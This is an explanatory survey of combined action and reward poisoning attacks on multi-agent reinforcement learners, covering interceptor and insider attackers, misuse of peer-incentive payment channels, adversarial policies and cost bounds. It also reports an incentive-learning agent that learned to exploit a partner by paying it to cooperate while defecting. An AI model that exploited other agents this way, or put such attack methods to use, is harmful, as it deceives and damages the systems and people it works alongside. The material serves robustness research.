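# Combined manipulation of actions and rewards in multi-agent learning

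## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and payments between agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs, called agents, into one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Its applications include cooperative robotics, traffic signal control and video games.

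An attacker can interfere with this kind of learning through two levers. The action lever is overriding another agent's action or choosing one's own actions to harm or steer the others. The reward lever is interfering with the rewards from which agents learn. A combined attack uses both. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a mixed attack and study an outsider who sits between the agents and their environment. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, study a robot inside the team that can misuse both its own actions and the payments that teammates send one another. Both lines of work use terms from reinforcement learning and game theory, and the experiments repeatedly use three small games.

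### One learner

At each time step $t$ an agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment (for a robot, roughly, where everything in the room stands), picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise its expected value:

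$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Policy gradient methods do this by nudging $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

Most implementations first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the agent would have expected anyway. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, note that subtracting a term that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. An agent therefore learns only from differences between actions, and a bonus that is the same whatever the agent does has no effect on its learning on average. The formula also has no term for the source of a reward.

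### Several learners

A Markov game extends this set-up to several agents. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, and their joint action determines both the probabilities of the next state and each agent's own reward. The agents' reward functions may coincide, conflict, or partly coincide and partly conflict. In Liu and Lai's version, the agents play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, for a total of $T=KH$ steps.

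With several learners there is no longer a best policy in the abstract, because what works for one agent depends on what the others are doing. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most while the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how badly an equilibrium can turn out. Each cell gives Agent 1's payoff first:

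| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, by a margin of 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both agents would do better under mutual cooperation.

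A coarse correlated equilibrium does not require agents to choose independently. A shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and the recommendations form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by ignoring the signal and committing to its own policy while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but some games also have coarse correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two concepts coincide, because an agent gains 1 whenever it replaces cooperation with defection.

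Regret measures how far a learner fell short over its whole history. It compares what agent $i$ earned with what the best single policy would have earned against the same play by the others:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i=\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}\right].$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward in an episode, $\pi^k$ is what all agents played in episode $k$, and $\pi_{-i}^k$ is what everyone except $i$ played. If each episode is one round of the table above, an agent's regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A learner has sub-linear regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step tends to zero. When every agent's regret is sub-linear, the joint play averaged over all episodes approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Liu and Lai prove their main result for learners with sub-linear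 regret, whatever algorithm they use.

### Three social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which agents that each optimise their own reward miss the best outcome for the group. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, describe the Prisoner's Dilemma through four payoffs: $T$ for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for being exploited. The dilemma exists whenever $T>R>P>S$, where $T>R$ represents greed and $P>S$ represents fear. In the table above, $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ are 0, −1, −2 and −3.

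The experiments use the iterated version, in which the agents play repeated rounds and see the previous joint action. An agent can therefore reciprocate by cooperating for as long as the other does, but ordinary learners rarely learn to do this. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024), two policy gradient learners that each treated the other as part of the environment received an average reward of −1.98, close to the reward for complete mutual defection.

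*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Escape Room game. In ER($N$,$M$), $N$ agents move between a starting point, a lever and a door. An agent at the door receives +10 if at least $M$ others are pulling the lever. An agent that pulls the lever receives −1. If fewer than $M$ agents pull it, any other change of position also gives −1, while staying put gives 0. The episode ends when an agent exits or after five steps, so the agents at the lever do not get a turn at the door. The best possible team return is $10-1=9$ in ER(2,1) and $10-2=8$ in ER(3,2).

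In any single step of ER(2,1), an agent earns −1 for pulling the lever and 0 for staying put, whatever the other agent does, so selfish learners have no reason to pull it. Yang and colleagues' plain policy gradient agents either stayed at the start or walked to a door that nobody was holding open, and the team's return was negative. The PIMbot experiments use ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3).

*PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2023 paper, adds Stag Hunt for two, three and four agents. Hunting the stag gives a reward of +5, but only if all $N$ agents hunt it. Hunting a hare gives +1 regardless of what the others do. Fear can lead an agent to hunt hares, but greed cannot, because an agent that expects everyone else to hunt the stag does best by joining in. Both "everyone hunts the stag" and "everyone hunts hares" are Nash equilibria.

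Li and colleagues give no payoff for a failed stag hunt. If that payoff is zero, as is usual, the game also has a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a public coin toss decides whether all agents hunt the stag or hares. If the others follow the coin, an agent's expected payoff is 3 for following it too, 2.5 for always hunting the stag and 1 for always hunting hares, so no agent gains by ignoring it. Under the same assumption, cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. If each of the others joins the hunt independently with probability $p$, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only when $5p^{N-1}>1$. This requires $p$ above 0.20 for two agents, 0.45 for three and 0.58 for four.

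### Paying others to cooperate

In Escape Room, the agent that leaves gains 10 and the agent at the lever loses 1, so both would gain if the first gave the second more than 1 but less than 10 of its reward. Peer incentives let one learning agent send reward to another in this way to influence what it learns.

The obvious way to let agents reward each other is to add a "give reward" action and have them learn when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that this should work poorly because a payment changes the receiver's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. In their Escape Room experiments, agents with a give-reward action sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely from run to run.

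Their own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent $i$ has an incentive function with parameters $\eta^i$. The function takes the agent's observation $o^i$ and the actions $a^{-i}$ that the others have just chosen, and outputs a payment to each of them. Agent $j$ then receives

$$r^j_t = r^{j,\mathrm{env}}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)+\sum_{i\neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t,a^{-i}_t),$$

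the environment's reward plus everything that the others paid it. Learning proceeds on two levels. First the agents play an episode and each receiver takes a policy gradient step on this total, moving its parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$. Then they play a second episode with the new policies, and each giver adjusts its payments to raise its own environment reward in that second episode, less a weighted charge for what it paid out in the first. The gradient of the reward part follows the chain of influence:

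$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i .$$

The first factor is how $i$'s payments changed what $j$ learned, and the second is how that change affected $i$'s own reward. To compute these factors, a giver must know or estimate how the receivers learn. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which agents estimated one another's policies. It solved ER(2,1) and ER(3,2), but more slowly.

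The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose Agent 1 pays $\eta_C$ when Agent 2 cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects. Agent 2's probability of cooperating then moves in proportion to

$$\eta_C-\eta_D-1,$$

where the 1 is the margin by which defection beats cooperation in the table. Agent 2 learns to cooperate once the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than that. Agent 1, for its part, gains exactly 2 from the other's cooperation whatever it does itself (−1 instead of −3, or 0 instead of −2), so its updates keep pushing $\eta_C$ up and $\eta_D$ down. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation. Paying is free in that proof, as it was in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

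In Yang and colleagues' implementation of LIO, the last layer of the incentive function keeps each payment between zero and a maximum, so an agent can reward another agent but not fine it. The maximum is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room, enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. Over 20 runs per game, teams of these agents came close to the best possible return in ER(2,1) and ER(3,2), and to the joint payoff of −2 from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

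One of their side experiments bears more directly on manipulation. They paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner that could receive payments but not send them. The LIO agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate, and the joint environment reward settled near −3, the table's value for one-sided exploitation. The agent learned this strategy by maximising its own reward, although nobody had designed it as an attacker. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's cooperation deteriorated in three of their four test settings when they changed the size of the rewards during training, even though the dilemma stayed the same.

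Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators do not use payments. Each of these agents gives itself an extra reward for returning good with good and harm with harm, using only the ordinary actions of the game. It estimates how much another agent's action raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what that agent does on average, and keeps a running balance of influence received minus influence exerted. The extra reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of the Reciprocator's latest action on the other agent, so the Reciprocator is rewarded for helping when the balance is positive and for hurting when it is negative. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the ordinary learner it played against averaged −1.06, both close to the −1 of full cooperation. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on that game and on Coins, a grid game in which players cooperate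 by collecting their own coins and leaving the other player's alone. Another agent can affect a Reciprocator's extra reward through its behaviour but cannot send it a reward directly.

Under LIO, part of what a receiver learns from is a number that another agent chose. *MEDIATE* (2024), which proposes a token-based payment scheme, notes that agents process peer rewards just as they process rewards from the environment, and the policy gradient does not let them tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LIO's receivers cannot reject a payment, and they leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. Altmann and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their own scheme, DRIVE, where an agent that reports false reward differences can bring unjustified penalties on its neighbours. LIO's cap on payments is little protection, because it is part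 of the sender's network. A sender with a different network can transmit any number, and Nikkhoo and colleagues point out that the receiver runs no sanity check on the payments. A hostile team member can therefore influence its teammates' learning through a channel built for cooperation, as well as through its own actions.

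## What counts as manipulating actions and what counts as manipulating rewards

An attacker can be a hostile team member or an outsider positioned between the agents and their environment. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study the second kind, which they call a man in the middle, for a single learner in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a group of drones learns to patrol a conservation area, and poachers could falsify both the actions the drones execute and the feedback they learn from.

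### Two positions and two levers

At each step, a victim in state $s$ chooses an action $a$. The outsider, or interceptor, may replace it with $\tilde a$, another action available to the victim. The environment then produces a reward $r$ and a next state for $\tilde a$, and the interceptor may replace $r$ with $\tilde r$ before the victim receives it. In Liu and Lai's model, the victims do not know that the interceptor exists, so each treats $\tilde r$ and the next state as consequences of the action it chose.

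A participant attacker is one of the agents. It chooses its own actions and, if the team uses peer incentives, the rewards it gives the other agents.

| | Interceptor | Participant attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Action lever** | Replaces a victim's action before it takes effect | Chooses its own action to harm or steer the others |
| **Reward lever** | Replaces a victim's reward before the victim receives it | Adds a payment to a teammate's reward |
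| **Can it respond to the victims' current actions?** | Yes, with both levers | Only with its payments, under LIO's rules |
| **Beyond its control** | How the environment responds to an executed action | The victims' actions and their environment rewards |

The third row follows from the order of play. A participant attacker moves at the same time as its teammates, so it cannot punish a defection with its own action until the next step. In LIO, an agent gives rewards after the others act, so it can respond to their actions immediately.

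"Manipulating an agent's policy" can therefore mean overriding the actions an agent executes, changing one's own policy, or causing another agent to learn a different policy. Overriding an action doesn't change the victim's policy. For example, a robot that went right because its action was overridden may still have chosen to turn left. Nikkhoo and colleagues use "policy manipulation" for an attacker's changes to its own behaviour. Liu and Lai's attacker wants the victims to learn a target policy, which is a result of the attack rather than something the attacker manipulates directly. The LIO agent that defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating changed that learner's policy without overriding its actions.

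Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use one term for two of these meanings. They define an attack on actions as replacing or perturbing the output of the victim's policy. In their experiment, however, the attacker takes over one team member and trains it as a "traitor" against its teammates. The two descriptions overlap when the attacker overrides every action of one agent, since that amounts to controlling it. But the victim in the definition is the agent whose actions are altered, while the victims in the experiment are its teammates.

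### The altered game

The usual way to analyse these attacks is to treat the attacker and the environment together as a new game. Let $A(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ be the probability that the environment receives the joint action $\mathbf a'$ when the agents chose $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. Liu and Lai give the transition probabilities of the new game as

$$P'(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\mathbf a'}A(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a').$$

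If the attacker also adds an amount $\epsilon_i(s,\mathbf a)$ to agent $i$'s reward, that agent's average reward becomes

$$R'_i(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\mathbf a'}A(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,R_i(s,\mathbf a')+\epsilon_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

The victims learn in the game with $P'$ and $R'$, so their algorithms may work perfectly and still lead them to behaviour that is bad for them in the original game.

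The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows both terms at work. Suppose an interceptor wants Agent 2 to cooperate. Whenever Agent 2 chooses to defect, the interceptor turns the defection into cooperation with probability $q$ and deducts $d$ from the reward. Against a cooperating Agent 1, defection now earns Agent 2 an average of $-q-d$, compared with $-1$ for cooperation. Against a defecting Agent 1, it earns $-2-q-d$, compared with $-3$. In both cases the advantage of defecting has shrunk from 1 to

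$$1-q-d.$$

Cooperation becomes the best response once $q+d$ exceeds 1. Overriding every defection ($q=1$) only makes Agent 2 indifferent, because both choices then lead to the same executed action. Adding any deduction makes cooperation strictly better. In this game, a deduction of more than 1 would also work without overrides, but that is not true in every game.

The sums in the two formulas also show the limits of manipulating actions. Overriding can only mix the outcomes of existing actions. It cannot cause a transition from $s$ to $s'$ if no joint action leads there, and an average reward produced by overrides alone stays between the lowest and highest average rewards available in that state. Rangi and colleagues contrast this with a strictly more powerful attacker that changes the environment's dynamics directly.

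The same formulas cover an attacker who is one of the agents, provided $A$ is restricted so that the executed joint action can differ from the expected one only in the attacker's own component. The attacker's payments supply $\epsilon_i$. To the victims, a teammate with a strange but fixed policy is part of the environment.

When $A$ manipulates only rewards, it changes the payoffs and leaves every action as it is. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies this case for an administrator who replaces a game's payoff matrix at a cost that depends on the size of the change. The administrator could be an attacker who has hacked the payoffs, or a policymaker who wants people to volunteer for a public task. Defenders who check for small payoff changes raise the attacker's cost, possibly enough to make leaving the game alone the attacker's best option.

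The altered game is fixed only if the attacker's behaviour depends solely on the current state and actions, as in Liu and Lai's strategies. Rangi and colleagues allow reward changes that depend on the whole history. If an attacker uses such changes, or is a participant that is still learning, its victims face a game that changes as they play.

### Attack cost, attack loss and knowledge

Liu and Lai measure the interference with $m$ agents over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps by the attack cost:

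$$\mathrm{Cost}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathbb 1(\tilde a^k_{i,h}\neq a^k_{i,h})+|\tilde r^k_{i,h}-r^k_{i,h}|\right).$$

The first term is 1 for every overridden action and 0 otherwise. The second is the absolute change to the reward. Since $r$ is the reward for the executed action, the second term does not count an override's effect on the reward again. Rangi and colleagues use the same two quantities for a single learner.

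Adding the number of overridden actions to the amount of reward changed makes the total cost depend on the scale of the rewards. In the example above, each attempted defection costs the interceptor $q+d$ on average, so every successful mix of overrides and deductions costs more than 1. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, an override would still cost 1, but a deduction on its own would have to exceed 10. Liu and Lai fix the scale by confining original and altered rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so no single reward change can cost more than an override.

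The attack loss measures how far the victims fall short of the attacker's goal. If the goal is a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, the loss counts departures from it:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_1=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\left(a^k_{i,h}\neq\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s^k_h)\right).$$

The formula contains the chosen action $a$, not the executed action $\tilde a$. An attacker can control which actions are executed by overriding every unwanted action forever, but this does not reduce its loss, because the victims have not learned anything.

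If the attacker has its own reward function, the loss is instead the maximum reward possible under that function minus the reward the victims' policies yield under it. To harm agent $i$, the attacker can use $1-R_i$ as its reward function. To benefit a group of agents, it can use the sum of their rewards.

An attack is successful if its loss is sub-linear in the number of steps $T$, and efficient if its cost is also sub-linear. An attack is not efficient if the attacker must keep interfering at a constant rate. It can be efficient if the attacker interferes only with unwanted actions, because the victims choose those actions less often as they learn.

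These measures suit an interceptor better than a participant. A team member that sabotages the task with its own actions overrides nobody else's, so its attack cost is zero. Payments could count as changes to rewards, but then the attack cost of any constant payment, such as the one PIMbot's attacker sends, grows linearly with $T$. "Efficient" therefore has no settled meaning for a participant attacker.

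The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Liu and Lai's white-box attacker knows the game completely. Their gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' algorithms, but it has a target policy. Their black-box attacker has only its own reward function and must explore to discover which policy would maximise it. Other papers use these terms differently. Rangi and colleagues call an attacker black-box if it does not know the environment, even though it has a target policy and would be gray-box in Liu and Lai's terms. In work on trained neural networks, "black-box" usually means that the attacker cannot inspect the victim's weights.

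### Victims that are still learning and victims that have finished

The effect of manipulating rewards depends heavily on whether the attack happens during training, when it can change what the victims learn, or afterwards, when their policies are fixed. An ordinary trained policy takes in an observation and produces an action, with no input for rewards, so changing its rewards or giving it extra ones does not affect its behaviour.

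Guo and colleagues tested action and reward manipulation separately, under different conditions. They trained four teams of agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II, using two common learning algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, on each of two maps. Without attacks, the teams won between 97% and 100% of their games. The reward attack, carried out during training, reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode, and all four teams then lost every game. The highest rewards came from damaging and killing enemies, so the agents learned to avoid doing this, and many ran away. The traitor attack, carried out after training, reduced the win rate to 0% for three teams and 6% for the fourth. These similar results do not show that the two kinds of manipulation are equally powerful, because the reward attack corrupted the whole team's training, while the traitor attack put a single bad agent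 among teammates that were already trained.

For victims with fixed policies, there is a general method for finding the attacker's best plan. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, split each step into four moments at which an attacker could intervene:

1. The environment enters a state, which the attacker may change.
2. The victim is about to receive an observation, which the attacker may change.
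3. The victim has chosen an action, which the attacker may change before the environment receives it.
4. The environment has produced a reward, which the attacker may change before the victim receives it.

At each moment the attacker has a set of feasible manipulations, which may exclude changes that are physically impossible or too easy to detect. The attacker's reward could be the negative of the victim's, or 1 whenever the action matches a target policy.

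The attacker's problem is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which McMahan and colleagues call a meta-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of one agent acting in an environment.) The meta-MDP's state is whatever has happened so far within the current step, and its actions are the feasible manipulations. The victim's fixed policy helps determine what happens next. Because one original step becomes four, the discount factor per move is $\gamma^{1/4}$. McMahan and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. An attacker that knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute this attack by planning, and one that knows neither can learn it by repeatedly attacking the same victim.

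The interceptor's combined attack is the case where the attacker can act only at the third and fourth moments. The method also covers several victims by treating their joint action as one large action. McMahan and colleagues show that the computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not change them. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of victims, so ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions.

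The result does not extend easily to victims that are still learning. McMahan and colleagues allow policies that depend on a limited amount of history, but the meta-MDP must then store that history. A learner's behaviour depends on its entire history, so the number of cases grows very quickly. This helps explain why Liu and Lai, who attack learners, call the optimal attack difficult to find and instead look for one with sub-linear cost and loss.

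The two papers also score success differently. McMahan and colleagues' procedure calculates the attacker's reward from the executed action, so an interceptor that overrides every unwanted action can get a perfect score for matching a target policy that the victim never adopts.

### Hard cases

Changing $A$ counts as manipulating actions, and changing $\epsilon_i$, the amount added to a victim's reward, counts as manipulating rewards. Some tactics in the PIMbot papers are hard to classify without this test.

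Nikkhoo and colleagues class ignoring incoming payments as incentive manipulation, since the attacker interferes with the payment channel. Their attacker learns only from its environment reward but still pays its teammates by the usual LIO rule. This changes the attacker's own objective, which affects its teammates through its actions, but adds nothing false to their rewards. By the test above, ignoring payments therefore counts as manipulating actions. It also harms a team that depends on payments, because the teammates lose their means of influencing the attacker. But an agent with no hostile intent might do the same because it cares only about its own reward.

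Reversing the sign of a reward can count as manipulating either actions or rewards, depending on whose learning it corrupts. Nikkhoo and colleagues class an attacker's reversal of its own reward as policy manipulation, even though it changes a reward. This classification fits because only the attacker learns from the changed reward, and it affects its teammates through its subsequent actions. When Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the team's rewards, it was a reward attack because the victims themselves learned from the false rewards.

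An agent that reverses its own reward does not always harm others. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that minimises its own reward will cooperate, and its opponent can earn the maximum reward of 0 by defecting. The reversal reliably harms the team only if the agents share one reward, as in StarCraft. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with training methods that search for flaws in cooperative agents. These methods give the agents an incentive to sabotage themselves, which blocks the task and stops further learning.

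A "give reward" action is a borderline case. It is formally one of the sender's actions, but it counts as manipulating rewards because it directly changes the receiver's reward.

### Observation attacks and adversarial policies

An observation attack changes what the victim perceives so that the victim itself chooses the wrong action. McMahan and colleagues compared this with an action attack, which overrides the victim's actions, in a small example. The victim had 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid, earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored regions. Without an attack, the victim scored 3. The optimal observation attack reduced the score to −100 by misleading the victim about its position so that it walked into lava. The optimal action attack forced the victim into lava and reduced the score to −160.

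Observation attacks are also harder to defend against. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They give an efficient method against all the other attacks, including combined changes to actions and rewards, for tasks of fixed length in which the victim sees the full state. This method again requires that rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker cannot change them.

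An adversarial policy is a behavior that makes a trained agent fail. The attacker controls one agent and trains it against victims whose policies are fixed, without tampering with their observations or rewards. The victims' observations are accurate but unlike anything they learned to handle. According to Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This attack manipulates only the actions of the attacker's own agent, and it takes place after the victims have been trained.

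Li, Guo and colleagues adapted the idea to cooperative teams, where one attacker has to mislead many victims. During training, their attacker receives

$$r^{\alpha}+\lambda I,$$

where $r^\alpha$ rewards harm to the team, $I$ rewards influence over the victims and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To calculate $I$, one network predicts each victim's next action, and a second learning agent proposes the action for each victim that would be worst for the team in the long run. The influence reward is higher the closer the predictions come to these targets.

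Li, Guo and colleagues derived their measure from a simpler one, the mutual information between the attacker's action and a victim's next action (how much knowing one reveals about the other). They removed the part that rewards an attacker for adapting its own behaviour to what the victims were going to do anyway. When they put that part back, the attack did worse in one simulated robot task than Gleave and colleagues' simpler method.

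The full method outperformed the rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In StarCraft II, the victims arrived at the battle in separate groups and scattered their fire over many enemies. Li, Guo and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small physical robots trained to gather in one place, where it scored significantly better than every rival method in ten trials each. In the final positions they photographed, the attacker had lured one of its nine victims away from the others, which no rival attack achieved.

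The attacker does not need to take part in the victims' task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents that affect the victims only through the shared environment. The bystanders cannot see the victims' rewards, so they learned from two visible signs of failure, damage to the victims and delays to their task. Peng and colleagues report that the bystanders reduced the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations.

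In all these cases, the defenders may not know what the attacker wants. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models a deployed team facing an attacker whose objective could lie anywhere in a continuous range.

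## Why one lever can fail where two succeed: the case of a single learner

Rangi and colleagues prove that there are environments and target policies for which an interceptor cannot succeed by falsifying rewards alone or by overriding actions alone, even if it knows the environment completely. With both levers, it succeeds for every target policy. The proof depends on three premises:

1. The rewards that reach the learner must stay between 0 and 1, like the true rewards.
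2. The attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the target policy. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker leaves both the action and its reward alone.
3. The learner is order-optimal. Over $K$ episodes of fixed length $H$, its regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Success means that, in the altered game, the target policy is worth more than any departure from it at every state and step, so a tie counts as failure.

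### Two states and two steps

Rangi and colleagues use an environment with two states, two actions and two steps per episode. Action $a_1$ keeps the learner in its current state and earns an average of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Action $a_2$ earns 1 and moves the learner to the other state. The attacker wants the learner to choose $a_1$ everywhere.

From state 1, the target policy is worth $0.25+0.25=0.5$. This is the worst the learner can do, while choosing $a_2$ twice would earn 2. The attacker has trouble when the learner departs from the target policy by choosing $a_2$ first and $a_1$ second. The table shows the lowest value that each attacker can give this departure, except in the last row, which shows its value under Rangi and colleagues' own attack.

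| Attacker's levers | Reward seen at step 1 | State at step 2 | Reward seen at step 2 | Value of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Rewards only | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An attacker that can change only rewards can report a reward of 0 for $a_2$, but the learner still moves to state 2. There it chooses $a_1$, the target action, so the attacker has to let it collect the 0.6. Departing from the target policy by taking $a_2$ therefore earns the learner 0.1 more than following it.

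An attacker who can manipulate only actions can replace $a_2$ with $a_1$. The learner then stays in state 1 and earns exactly what the target policy would have earned. Since its regret is zero whichever action it chooses, the learner has no reason to stop choosing $a_2$, and the attacker might have to keep overriding that choice forever.

With both levers, the attacker replaces $a_2$ with $a_1$ and reports a reward of 0. The replacement keeps the learner out of state 2, and the false reward makes choosing $a_2$ look worse than choosing the target action.

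The same comparison works in any environment. Let $V^\dagger_h(s)$ be the value of following the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ from state $s$ at step $h$, and suppose the learner departs once by choosing $a$ and then returns to the target policy. With rewards only, the attacker can reduce the value of the departure to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\dagger_{h+1}(s').$$

This removes the immediate reward but not the rewards the learner can expect from the next state onward. If those expected rewards are worth at least $V^\dagger_h(s)$, the attack fails.

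An attacker who can only override actions can reduce the value of a departure to that of the worst available action, $\min_{a'}Q^\dagger_h(s,a')$, where $Q^\dagger_h(s,a')$ is the value of taking $a'$ and then following the target policy. This is enough if some action is strictly worse than the target action. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, which predates their work on several learners, Liu and Lai (2021) prove that overrides alone can force any such target policy on a learner with sub-linear regret, at sub-linear cost. Rangi and colleagues' example fails this condition because $a_1$ is the worst action in both states. Overrides alone would be enough if there were a third action that earned 0.1 and left the learner where it is, because replacing $a_2$ with that action would make the departure worth $0.1+0.25=0.35$.

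With both levers, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports 0. The departure is then worth

$$V^\dagger_h(s)-R\left(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s)\right),$$

where $R(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s))$ is the average reward for the target action. The learner goes where the target policy would have taken it but misses one reward. As long as that reward is positive on average, departing is strictly worse. Rangi and colleagues assume that all average rewards are positive for this reason. They extend the argument to policies with several departures by working backwards from the last step of the episode.

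### The cost of the combined attack

The learner's own regret guarantee limits what the attacker has to spend. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the lowest average reward for any target action. Each departure costs the learner at least $\mu_{\min}$ in the altered game, so if it departs $N$ times and its regret there is $\mathrm{Reg}$,

$$\mu_{\min}N\le \mathrm{Reg}.$$

For each departure, the attacker overrides one action and changes the reward by at most 1. The attack cost is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}/\mu_{\min}$, which is of order $\sqrt T$ for an order-optimal learner. In the example, $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.25, so a learner with regret of exactly $\sqrt K$ would depart at most 400 times in 10,000 episodes (2% of its steps) and at most 4,000 times in a million (0.2%).

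The attacker does not need to know or estimate anything about the environment. It looks up the target action for the current state and, if the learner chooses a different action, substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Liu and Lai later extended this approach to several learners.

Rangi and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker that knows the environment. The attacker reports a reward a small amount $\epsilon$ below the target action's average, instead of 0. This is less conspicuous, but the learner now loses only $\epsilon$ each time it departs from the target action, so the bound on the number of departures rises to $\mathrm{Reg}/\epsilon$.

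No attack that works on every order-optimal learner can have a cost of lower order than $\sqrt T$. The argument uses a learner designed to withstand corruption. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its regret in the true environment is of order

$$\sqrt T+C^2,$$

where $C$ is the total corruption of rewards and transition probabilities. The bound holds even if the attacker sees each action before it interferes. If $C$ grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this regret would be sub-linear. But a learner that keeps following a target policy worse than the best one loses a fixed amount per episode, so its regret is linear. The attacker must therefore cause corruption of at least order $\sqrt T$. Overrides and reward changes add to $C$ in proportion to the attack cost, so the cost must be at least of that order too.

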